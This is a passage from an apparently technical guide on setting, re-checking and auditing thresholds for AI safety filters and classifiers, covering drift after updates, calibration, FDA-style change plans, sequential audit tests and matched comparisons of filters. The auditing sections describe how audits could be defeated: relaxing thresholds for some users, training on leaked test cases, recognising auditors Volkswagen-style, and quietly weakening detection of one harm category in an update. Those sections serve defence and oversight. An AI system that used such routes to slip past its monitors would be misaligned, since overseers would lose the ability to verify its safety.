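| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
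| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts that reach the threshold worked about as well as the formula, and it doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. However, only about ten of 1,000 prompts reach a 1% threshold, so the count is imprecise when the sample is small. The formula uses every score, but at a limit of 0.05% it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where real scores are least likely to follow a bell curve. A provider with a strict limit should therefore store more prompts and use the count. The general test is a poor substitute because it would flag nearly half of the updates that did no damage for engineers to investigate.

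### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

If the false-positive rate has changed, the provider can choose a new threshold using the new model's scores on the stored harmless prompts. This takes one pass through the prompts and no new labels. In the nine phase 1 cells, choosing a new threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

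Resetting the threshold does not restore the detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. A provider that declared a limit on misses has to test the new threshold on harmful prompts too, and may find that no threshold now meets both limits.

The stored prompts must also resemble current harmless traffic. Choosing a threshold that flags the same share of live requests as before fails when the number of harmful requests changes. When Shire and Kim simulated a rise in harmful prompts from 1% to 5% of traffic, the threshold rose to keep the share of flags constant, and the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

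As with any calibration set, the provider should protect the stored prompts from tampering by restricting access and verifying them before each use. The supplier of an update could also weaken detection of one kind of harm without changing the overall rates much. Shire and Kim found that a separate set of labelled harmful prompts revealed such an attack when the other checks did not. This set has to cover every declared category and stay secret. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

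### When the inputs change and the model does not

A provider can lose its operating point without changing the model, by using the detector on a new kind of input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a small safety model that decides a case itself when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. They set the threshold on their development data so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases. They then tested the model on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, including records of AI agents using tools and cases that each came with their own safety policy.

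| Benchmark | Cases decided, without confidence training | Cases decided, with confidence training |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% |

A service with 10,000 cases a day would have planned for at most 2,000 reviews, but the version without confidence training would have sent between 5,800 and 6,600 cases for review.

The better version had learned from the same cases written in several formats. The training moved its confidence towards the average probability it gave the right answer across those formats, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. This version came much closer to 80%, but still fell short on all three benchmarks.

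Accuracy figures would have hidden the problem. On ATBench, the version without confidence training had a higher F1 on the cases it decided (87.5, compared with 75.0 for the other version) because it decided only the easier ones. A provider therefore needs to monitor the share of cases its system decides as well as how well it decides them.

The guarantees from the previous section don't cover changes in models or traffic. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, calls for harmless data from the new setting whenever the classifier, input processing or population changes.

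### Cisco's fixed scale for every release

A provider whose customers choose their own thresholds has to preserve many operating points at once. In Cisco's example, a customer blocks about 1 in 1,000 requests, and retraining the detector should not silently change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes Cisco's solution, which converts each detector's raw scores to a scale where each value corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate.

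| Calibrated score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

Between these points the scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0.40 corresponds to about 0.32%. For each release, Cisco's method works as follows:

1. Run the new detector on a large set of harmless cases and sort the scores.
2. Estimate the false-positive rate at each score from its rank. The rate at the k-th highest of n scores is roughly k ÷ n, with a small correction.
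3. Match each rate to its value on the fixed scale.
4. Ship the resulting conversion table with the detector.

A customer can then block at 0.50, send alerts at 0.30 and add notes to its logs at 0.10, and keep those settings when the detector changes. Because the raw threshold behind 0.50 may change with each release, a declaration for such a system should also record the raw threshold so that an auditor can reproduce the decisions.

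Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of credit-card transactions. He fitted the table on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on another 139,315. The false-positive rate was 1.02% at the 1% setting and 0.1005% at the 0.1% setting. At the 0.01% setting it was 0.0093%, but that figure is based on 13 false positives, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used one detector and split one dataset, so it shows that the table works for new cases of the same kind. Berlin didn't test the method across successive releases or on changing traffic.

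The number of harmless cases needed is roughly:

n = 4 ÷ (r² × p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error, at 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 cases, and estimating B's rate of 0.05% equally well takes 128,000. With Shire and Kim's 1,000 stored prompts and 1% target, the relative error is 63%, which helps explain why the method of counting prompts misclassified some updates.

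The scale covers only harmless cases. Cisco prefers this to estimating the probability of an attack, because attackers change their methods faster than ordinary users change their habits. Berlin judges detection separately by comparing how many attacks each candidate detector catches at the same false-positive rate. Cisco also says the method does not replace fresh harmless data or monitoring for drift.

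### What to re-test after each change

The tests a provider should run depend on what has changed.

| What changed | What to re-test |
|---|---|
| The underlying model, the detector, its prompt or the formatting of its input | Both error rates on stored cases, for every declared group and category, before release |
| The languages, products or kinds of input covered | Both error rates on newly collected cases of the new kind |
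| The rule or the labelling standard | Both error rates, after reviewers relabel the stored cases |
| Hardware only | The false-positive rate on stored harmless cases |
| Nothing that the provider knows of | The false-positive rate on live traffic and the miss rate on private harmful prompts, every month |

The check for hardware changes is lighter because, in a control test by Shire and Kim, moving Mistral-7B to a different type of processor changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3%. They tested only one model, so other providers should confirm the result on their own models.

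Reviewers can measure the false positive rate on live traffic by labelling only the flagged requests. At setting B, 128,000 live requests would produce about 74 flags, of which 64 would be false positives. The other requests don't need labelling because nearly all of them are harmless, and the few that aren't hardly affect the rate.

### Alarm levels set in advance

Alarm levels, like error limits, should be in the declaration before any results arrive. The levels below are invented but would suit the specimen declaration.

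| Monthly measurement | Expected | Investigate | Return to the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in 128,000 live requests | 64 | more than 80 or fewer than 48 | more than 128 |
| Misses among 200 private harmful prompts | 40 | more than 51 | more than 60 |

If the system is exactly at its limits, each level that triggers an investigation has about a 2% chance of being crossed by random variation alone. The provider should also investigate a low number of false positives, because it can mean that scores have dropped and harmful requests are getting through, as in the Mistral update that halved detection.

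The daily number of flags is a useful early warning, but it doesn't identify the cause of a change. Suppose the service normally flags 580 of its million daily requests and one day flags 1,080. The false-positive rate may have doubled, in which case about 7% of the flags are correct. Or the number of harmful requests may have risen from 100 to 725, in which case about 54% are correct. The provider could find out which by reading 100 of the flags. The count is much less useful for detecting missed harmful requests. If the detection rate halved, flags would fall only from 580 to 540, and a drop that large happens by chance about one day in 20.

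Alarms should compare each version with the declared limits as well as with the previous version. If ten updates each raised the false-positive rate by 20%, the rate would rise more than sixfold in total, but an alarm that triggers only when the rate doubles between consecutive versions would never go off.

### Changes approved in advance

The specimen declaration expires whenever the model changes. A provider that updates its model every month would have to renew the whole declaration each time, and might treat renewal as a formality. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in AI medical devices, whose manufacturers might otherwise need to submit a new application for each significant improvement.

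The FDA handles changes to medical devices through the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to sell the device. The current guidance, the August 2025 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

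In the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, the middle part of the plan, called the modification protocol, covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. A maker of skin-cancer software could, for example, seek permission to reset its threshold after retraining, provided the new version stays within stated limits on missed cancers and false alarms in a set of images reserved for testing.

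The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's rules for AI devices are also incomplete. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that broader guidance on managing such devices throughout their lives has been in draft since January 2025. The agency aims to finish it and to draft advice on generative AI in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

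The provider of a weapons filter could add a similar plan to its declaration:

- **Changes covered:** The provider may re-set the threshold after an update to the underlying model or the detector. The rule, the population and the error limits stay the same.
- **Method:** An engineer re-sets the threshold on stored harmless requests, then tests both error rates on separate cases for every declared group and category. If any limit fails, the old version stays in service.
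- **Likely effects:** The provider lists the groups and categories most likely to suffer from a changed threshold, and says how it will look for harm to them.

Under such a plan, a new threshold needs only a dated log entry with the test results, if the plan covers the change and every limit is still met. The provider needs a new declaration if no threshold meets the existing limits, or if it changes an error limit, the rule, the unit, the population, the labelling standard or the action that follows a flag. This requirement prevents the provider from relaxing a limit for convenience and recording the change as routine maintenance.

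Emergencies need separate rules. When attackers find a way through, the specimen lets the head of safety lower the threshold without anyone else's approval. This may push false positives above their limit, so the plan could make the change expire after seven days unless the provider has tested it and either shown that it meets the limits or issued a new declaration.

A medical manufacturer must persuade the FDA that its plan is sound before relying on it, whereas an AI company would usually approve its own plan. The specimen already requires a reviewer outside the product team to agree to threshold changes. That reviewer could also approve the plan, but would still work for the company unless it appointed an outsider. The company also faces attackers, unlike the maker of skin-cancer software, so its plan should require new attempts to break the filter after each major update.

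## Auditing a system against its declaration

An outside auditor can check whether a system still meets the limits its provider declared. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into tests, which measure how a system behaves, and controls, which cover records and procedures. An audit of a threshold needs both, because a test gives the error rates on the days of the audit and only the records can show whether the same threshold applied on other days.

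### The auditor's steps

1. Confirm that the detector, the rule and the threshold in use are the declared ones.
2. Draw test cases from the declared population.
3. Have reviewers label the cases under the declared standard, without seeing the scores.
4. Run the cases through the system and compute the false-positive rate and the miss rate.
5. Test each rate against its declared limit.
6. Check the logs for changes to the threshold since the declaration.

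A version number is weak evidence for the first step. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many products depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. The auditor can send the same few hundred requests at the start and end of the test and compare the scores. If the scores differ, something changed in between, and the auditor can't assume the results describe one system.

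The auditor should draw the harmless cases at random from live traffic, because a provider that supplies them can leave out the awkward ones. The harmful cases have to come from writers or testers, as they do in the provider's own tests, and the auditor should state this in the report.

Reviewers who know that the detector flagged a request may be more likely to call it harmful, so the audit would count some false positives as correct flags. The auditor should hide the scores and mix the flagged requests with a larger number of unflagged ones, because reviewers who receive only flagged requests can guess that the detector flagged them.

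A program can check the log against the specimen declaration. The system should have blocked every logged request that scored 0.92 or more and allowed every other one, unless the log records an authorised change. Buscemi and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among their controls. In a common design, each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone later edits an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Such a log can still be incomplete, but the auditor can test for missing entries by checking that the audit's own test requests appear in it.

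### A test on 20,000 harmless cases

Suppose a provider declares a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, and the auditor runs 20,000 harmless requests through the system. At exactly the limit, the system would flag about 20 of them. The auditor counts 31. The chance of 31 or more false positives at the limit is:

the sum, for i from 31 to 20,000, of C(20,000, i) × 0.001ⁱ × 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 1.3%

This p-value is below 5%, the usual level for such tests, so the system fails its declaration. The measured rate is 0.155%, with a 95% interval from 0.105% to 0.22%.

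Depending on the count, a sample of this size can show that the system meets the limit, show that it does not, or be inconclusive. A count of 25 would have been inconclusive.

| False positives in 20,000 cases | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | The true rate is below 0.1% |
| 13 to 28 | The test does not settle the matter |
| 29 or more | The true rate is above 0.1% |

The declaration therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove a breach, the audit misses a system with a true rate of 0.15% in 40% of cases. If the provider must prove compliance, the provider of a system with a true rate of 0.05% fails 21% of the time, even though the system is well within the limit. It is reasonable to require the provider to prove compliance before launch, when it can still improve the detector, and the auditor to prove a breach before anyone imposes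 a penalty.

The auditor should also set the significance level before counting. The system with 31 false positives fails at the 5% level but not at 1%, so an auditor who picks the level afterwards can choose the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends pre-registration, in which the auditor records the questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing any results.

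The auditor tests the miss rate separately. Suppose the limit is 20% and the system misses 46 of 200 harmful prompts, or 23%. A system exactly at the limit would miss that many or more about 17% of the time, so the auditor can't call this a breach. The auditor would report that the system exceeded its false positive limit and that the result on misses was inconclusive.

The more limits a declaration contains, the more likely a compliant system is to fail at least one test by chance. If "every other weapon category" in the specimen means five categories, the specimen contains 19 limits, including those for the ten languages. If the tests were independent, a system exactly at every limit would have up to a 62% chance of failing at least one test at the 5% level. The auditor can keep this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the limits. With equal shares of 0.26%, it would take 35 false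 positives instead of 29 to show a breach, so the auditor would need a larger sample to detect the same excess. The plan could instead reserve most of the 5% for the two overall limits, which would keep those tests sensitive but make the tests for single languages and categories less so.

### The same 31 flags without a declared limit

If the provider had declared no limit, the auditor would still measure a false-positive rate of 0.155%, but could not say whether the system was failing. The provider could say it had set the system for a rate of up to 0.2%. A system at that rate would flag about 40 of the 20,000 requests, so 31 would be consistent with that setting. A customer could reply that any competent provider would aim for 0.1%. They disagree about what the rate should be, and the auditor can't settle that by counting flagged requests.

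More data would not help. With two million cases and 3,100 false positives, the auditor would know that the rate was between 0.15% and 0.16%, but the provider could still give the same explanation.

The dispute over COMPAS had the same structure, but it involved two definitions of fairness instead of two limits. Vadlamani and colleagues think that safety is in a worse position than fairness. American regulators have written some fairness standards as numbers. Under the four-fifths rule, for example, a hiring procedure draws suspicion if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. But much work on AI safety assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. A provider's declaration supplies a numerical standard for one system, though not for the whole industry.

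### Auditing continuously

An audit in March gives little information about a threshold that an engineer changes in April. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". The auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking a constraint, such as the 0.1% limit, rather than issuing one verdict, and the provider intervenes when that risk becomes too high. They argue for this because traffic shifts, users react to the system, and correct labels may arrive late or never. Their position paper illustrates methods for fairness, so an auditor of safety filters has to find statistical methods elsewhere.

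The ordinary test is unsuitable for repeated checks because its 5% risk of wrongly failing a sound system applies to a single check of the data. An auditor who checks every week and stops at the first p-value below 5% risks a false alarm each time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a study with 100 such checks and got false positives 37.6% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is eventually certain if the checks never stop.

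A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping a running total that stays valid however often the auditor looks. Zhou and colleagues describe it as betting against the system. In its simplest form, the auditor compares the declared limit with a worse rate chosen beforehand, and multiplies the total after each case by the ratio of the two probabilities. For a limit of 0.1% and an alternative of 0.2%, the procedure is:

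1. Start with a total of 1.
2. After each false positive, multiply the total by 0.002 ÷ 0.001, which is 2.
3. After each harmless case that passes, multiply the total by 0.998 ÷ 0.999, which is about 0.999.
4. Declare a breach if the total ever reaches 20.

If the rate is exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999) = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with one pound and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 pounds. The chance of wrongly declaring a breach is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks the total after every case and hasn't planned when to stop. For another error level α, the auditor declares a breach when the total reaches 1 ÷ α.

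This protection makes the test less sensitive at any given sample size. After 20,000 cases with 31 false positives, the total is about 4.4, so the system that failed the ordinary test has not failed this one. It would take 34 false positives for the total to reach 20 at that point, while 29 are enough to fail the ordinary test. In return, the auditor can stop as soon as the total reaches 20, which takes about 8,400 cases on average if the true rate is 0.2%.

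A long record of good behaviour can delay the detection of a later failure. Suppose the system produces ten false positives in 20,000 cases, which is half its limit. The total falls to about two millionths. If the rate then jumps to 0.2%, the auditor needs about 42,000 further cases on average to detect the change, five times as many as with a fresh start. Zhou and colleagues include a version of the test that handles this by starting a new bet at every case and adding up the totals, with weights that sum to one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses similar restarts to monitor models that estimate credit risk. The auditor of a filter should also begin a new test after every declared update.

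*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on automated risk decisions, notes that nobody had yet applied these methods to judging evidence for governance. The methods also need timely labels. Reviewers can supply these for flagged requests but not for missed ones, so the auditor still has to send new harmful prompts regularly to check for misses.

### Searching for the group that fails

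The tests described so far use random samples, which are slow to reveal a failure confined to a small group. An auditor who suspects that a filter handles chemistry homework badly would want to send it more chemistry homework. Ordinary tests don't allow auditors to choose cases in response to earlier results, but Zhou and colleagues' sequential test does.

The audit tested a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The audit required at least 83% accuracy for every group that made up 5% or more of cases. A program chose each case based on the results of previous ones, without access to the categories, and it concentrated on the categories where the model was least accurate. In a separate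 experiment with simulated failures, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

Cases found by a targeted search cannot test an overall limit, because they over-represent whatever the system does badly. An auditor therefore needs a random sample to test the overall limits and a targeted search to test the groups.

A targeted search also makes a pass harder to interpret. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the system is sound for every sufficiently large group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. They also prove that no valid test can usefully certify a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget chosen in advance. Auditors who report finding no failing group should therefore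 state how many cases they tried and how they chose them.

### The access an auditor needs

With an ordinary customer account, an auditor can send requests and count refusals, but can't tell whether the filter or the model refused. The auditor also can't see flags that only send a conversation to a reviewer, or confirm that other customers face the same threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that a provider can make an earlier audit misleading by relaxing a filter threshold or changing the rules for some users or times of day.

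They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of the system, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | months | partial view of the system's workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
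| 3, high | several years | full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, unannounced inspections | several million dollars a year |

Level 1 is enough for measuring error rates. The auditor can switch the classifiers off to separate the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals, but still relies on the company's word that customers get the same settings. Level 2 is the lowest level that covers all six steps, because the auditor also checks that the tested system is the one in service. The auditor still assumes that the sampled logs are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An auditor who wants to rule out a falsified log needs level 4, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible today.

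Companies have mostly granted less than this. Brundage and colleagues report that in January 2026, most outside evaluators could only send queries and read the answers. Early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the test data, and some changed the model during the evaluation. Evaluators also complained of very low query limits. At 1,000 requests a day, the 20,000-case test would take 20 days, during which the provider might update the system.

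*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic gave US and UK government testers direct access to classifier scores. The UK's AI Security Institute confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An auditor with classifier scores can test the declared threshold, draw the whole ROC curve, and calculate how any other threshold would have performed.

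Private auditors may soon get similar access. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome outside evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators have employee-like access, assess continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It prioritizes risks from companies' internal use of AI, so the evaluators' remit would have to be widened to include checking public filters.

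Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. This timing is awkward for testing a declared limit, because the auditors may arrive before the standards exist.

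Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the underlying accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the history of financial auditing supports the concern. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They want to bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and urge a move away from auditors relying on those companies for income. They would also have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, so a missing threshold log would count against the provider.

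### Bad limits, leaked cases and disputed labels

As under the AI Act, a provider can pass every test in this procedure by declaring loose limits. Auditors need fixed criteria to give a clear verdict, but Brundage and colleagues also want them to choose their own metrics and criteria, because a company can otherwise technically keep its commitments without serving their purpose. An auditor can do both by reporting separately whether the system meets its declaration and whether the declared limits are good enough. The first finding comes from counting, while the second is a judgement that the auditor can support by stating how many harmful requests the limit would let through in a year.

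Leaked test cases make a system look better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 30% of harmful prompts, but its developers have trained it on half of the auditor's prompts and it now catches all of them. The auditor would measure a miss rate of 15%, and the detector would pass a limit of 20%. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the company can't observe, a promise not to keep or train on the cases, and canary data, which are distinctive entries that auditors can later use to check whether a model has trained on the set. Writing new prompts for each audit is more reliable, though it makes results harder to compare from year to year.

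The provider could also treat the auditor differently from its customers. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test. An auditor can guard against this by sending some cases from ordinary-looking accounts. Those accounts may appear to belong to attackers, so the auditor needs legal protection and an agreement with the provider's senior management that is kept secret from its engineers.

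Disputes over labels can change a verdict even when everyone is honest. In the 20,000-case test, if the provider persuades the auditor that three of the 31 flagged requests were really harmful, the count falls to 28. A system at the limit would reach or exceed that count 5.2% of the time, so the breach is no longer proved. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft report, keep their objections on record and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

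A provider has no reason to dispute the labels that help it, so corrections will tend to favour the system. The auditor can counter this by giving new reviewers a mix of disputed and undisputed cases without saying which are which. If the new reviewers disagree with one another about many of the disputed cases, the written definition is too vague to support a limit of 0.1%. The provider then has to rewrite the definition and issue a new declaration before another test would mean much.

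## Comparing systems at the same operating point

Vendors usually report results at their own thresholds, which makes it hard for a company to compare their filters. Suppose vendor X advertises a filter that catches 90% of weapons requests at a false-positive rate of 2%, and vendor Y advertises one that catches 70% at 0.1%. X's filter catches more weapons requests, but its false-positive rate is twenty times as high. In the million-request example, it would catch 20 more harmful requests than Y's and block about 19,000 more harmless ones.

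### How the order can reverse

The two advertised figures don't show which filter is better, because many ROC curves pass through each one. The table gives two curves that Y's filter might have, assuming bell-curve scores as in the earlier example.

| Filter | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Detection rate at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 90% (advertised) |
| Y, if harmful requests have similar scores | 70% (advertised) | 94% |
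| Y, if harmful requests have widely spread scores | 70% (advertised) | 85% |

In the first case, Y's filter is better at both rates, even though its advertised detection rate is 20 points lower. In the second, Y's is better at 0.1% and X's at 2%. The two advertised figures could describe a single filter at two thresholds if harmful requests had a mean score of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1.37.

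A buyer can settle the question by holding both filters to the same false-positive rate:

1. Collect one set of harmless cases and one set of harmful cases, and label them under one standard.
2. On part of the harmless set, find the threshold at which each filter reaches the chosen false-positive rate.
3. Freeze the thresholds and run both filters on the remaining cases.
4. Report each filter's detection rate, the false-positive rate it actually had on the test cases, and the number of cases it failed to score.
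5. Plot both curves around the chosen rate, for example from 0.03% to 0.3% for a limit of 0.1%.

A service that mainly needs to limit missed detections should instead compare false positive rates at a fixed detection rate. At a detection rate of 90%, X's filter flags 2% of harmless requests, while Y's flags about 1% in the first case and nearly 6% in the second.

Some filters built on language models return only the word "safe" or "unsafe", so there is no threshold to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwan, obtains a score from such a filter by reading the probability the model assigned to the word. The buyer needs access to those probabilities, which some vendors don't provide.

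Running both filters on the same harmful cases also makes small differences easier to detect. If Y's filter catches 140 of 200 cases and X's catches 120, the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap. But suppose Y's filter caught 35 cases that X's missed, and X's caught 15 that Y's missed. If the filters were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

### A matched comparison of music detectors

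*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) used this method on four detectors of AI-generated music. It set each detector's threshold on calibration tracks, allowing at most 5% false positives, and froze it before testing.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate on test tracks |
|---|---|---|
| ArtifactNet | 86.5% | 2.9% |
| Deezer's public detector | 62.4% | 7.2% |
| SpecTTTra | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| CLAM | 0% | 0% |

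The detectors ended up at different false-positive rates because the calibration set contained only 45 human-made tracks. A 5% limit therefore allowed only two false positives, so chance strongly affected each threshold. ArtifactNet's lead over the Deezer detector is still convincing, since it detected more AI-generated tracks with fewer false positives. If the ranking had been less clear, Oh would have needed a larger calibration set.

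CLAM detected nothing because so many human-made calibration tracks received its highest possible score that only a threshold above that score met the limit. At the usual threshold of 0.5, CLAM detected 88.9% of AI-generated tracks but also flagged 94.2% of human-made ones. It ranked third at 0.5 and last at the calibrated thresholds when systems were compared by the average of their detection rate and the share of human-made tracks they correctly passed.

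ArtifactNet also failed to score 17 of the 579 test tracks. When Oh counted every failure as an error, ArtifactNet's false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 13.5% and its detection rate didn't change, so all 17 tracks must have been human-made. A deployer has to decide what to do with tracks the detector can't score. If the deployer blocks them, ArtifactNet has more false positives than the Deezer detector.

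### When the curves cross

The curves for X's filter and the second version of Y's filter cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, where both catch 79% of harmful requests. Y's is the better choice for a service that limits false positives to 0.1%, and X's is better for one with a limit of 2%, so a single ranking would mislead one of them. Near the crossing, the filters are about equally good, and a service can choose between them on price and speed.

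*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared safety classifiers that wrote out their reasoning with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning usually raised overall accuracy. But with false positives held to 1%, one fine-tuned classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 77% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15% of safe ones.

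The cause was overconfidence. In one example, the classifier first gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as the reasoning went on. Such mistakes score as high as real violations, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many violations.

Reasoning sometimes improves detection at strict false-positive limits. When the task was to spot answers about COVID-19 that the source text did not support, one model caught 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it, again at 1% false positives. Averaging the two scores raised the detection rate to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues found that the average matched or beat the better method on nearly every dataset in that task, so combining two detectors is worth trying when their curves cross, though the provider has to pay to run both.

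*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) reports a more extreme case. Na built ResponseGuard, which screens a chatbot's answers without reasoning, and compared it with an existing guard that reasons first. The two had nearly the same F1 on harmful answers, 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

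Scores like these leave almost no choice of threshold. Suppose 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones score exactly 1. A threshold of 1 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The provider could flag a random fifth of the tied answers, which would reduce false positives to 1% and detection to 16%. A straight line between the two points on the ROC curve also gives 16% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, but no fixed threshold achieves it. A similar error from straight-line interpolation affected the false-positive rates of 19 of the 21 configurations in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*.

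Na's result is good evidence that the reasoning guard is unsuitable at the 1% limit, but it doesn't show how much better ResponseGuard is, because Na gives no detection rate for it at that limit. The only test that reports both of ResponseGuard's error rates used a much looser setting. Checking each answer sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones. ResponseGuard is clearly faster, taking 68 milliseconds per decision compared with about ten seconds for the reasoning guard.

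### Improvements that only move the threshold

A vendor can halve its false positives by raising the threshold, without improving the detector. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, therefore counts a change as an improvement only if the changed system has fewer false positives than the original would have with its threshold set to give the same detection rate.

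The study tested AI models that judge from pictures of construction sites whether a worker is dangerously close to an excavator. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous. Zhou tried several changes to the model's internal workings to correct this. Switching off a group of components cut the false-positive rate by 15 percentage points but also cut the detection rate by 10 points. Raising the threshold would have given the same result, so the change was not an improvement by Zhou's rule.

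A second correction did pass. It lowered the hazard score only when the model's own internal activity indicated that the worker was far away.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold alone | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Zhou's correction | 77.5% | 42.5% |

The corrected model would still raise a false alarm on more than four in ten safe scenes. The correction also depended on a separate probe to estimate distance, and on unedited photographs the probe did little better than chance. The result shows that the model contained useful information it wasn't using, but it doesn't provide a working alarm.

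Zhou's rule also applies to company announcements, such as Anthropic's August update to its biology safeguards. A comparison at the old detection rate would have shown whether the classifier had become more accurate or just more permissive.

### Safety indexes and grades

Public rankings of AI models have to combine missed harm and wrongful refusals into one result, or leave one of them out. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines them. The index uses five tests and takes a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the harmful requests. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by the severity of the harms, which include child abuse and weapons.

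The weights in a combined score can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 99%. A simple average puts B ahead, 94.5 to 89. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as answering harmless ones, A is ahead, 93.5 to 92.3.

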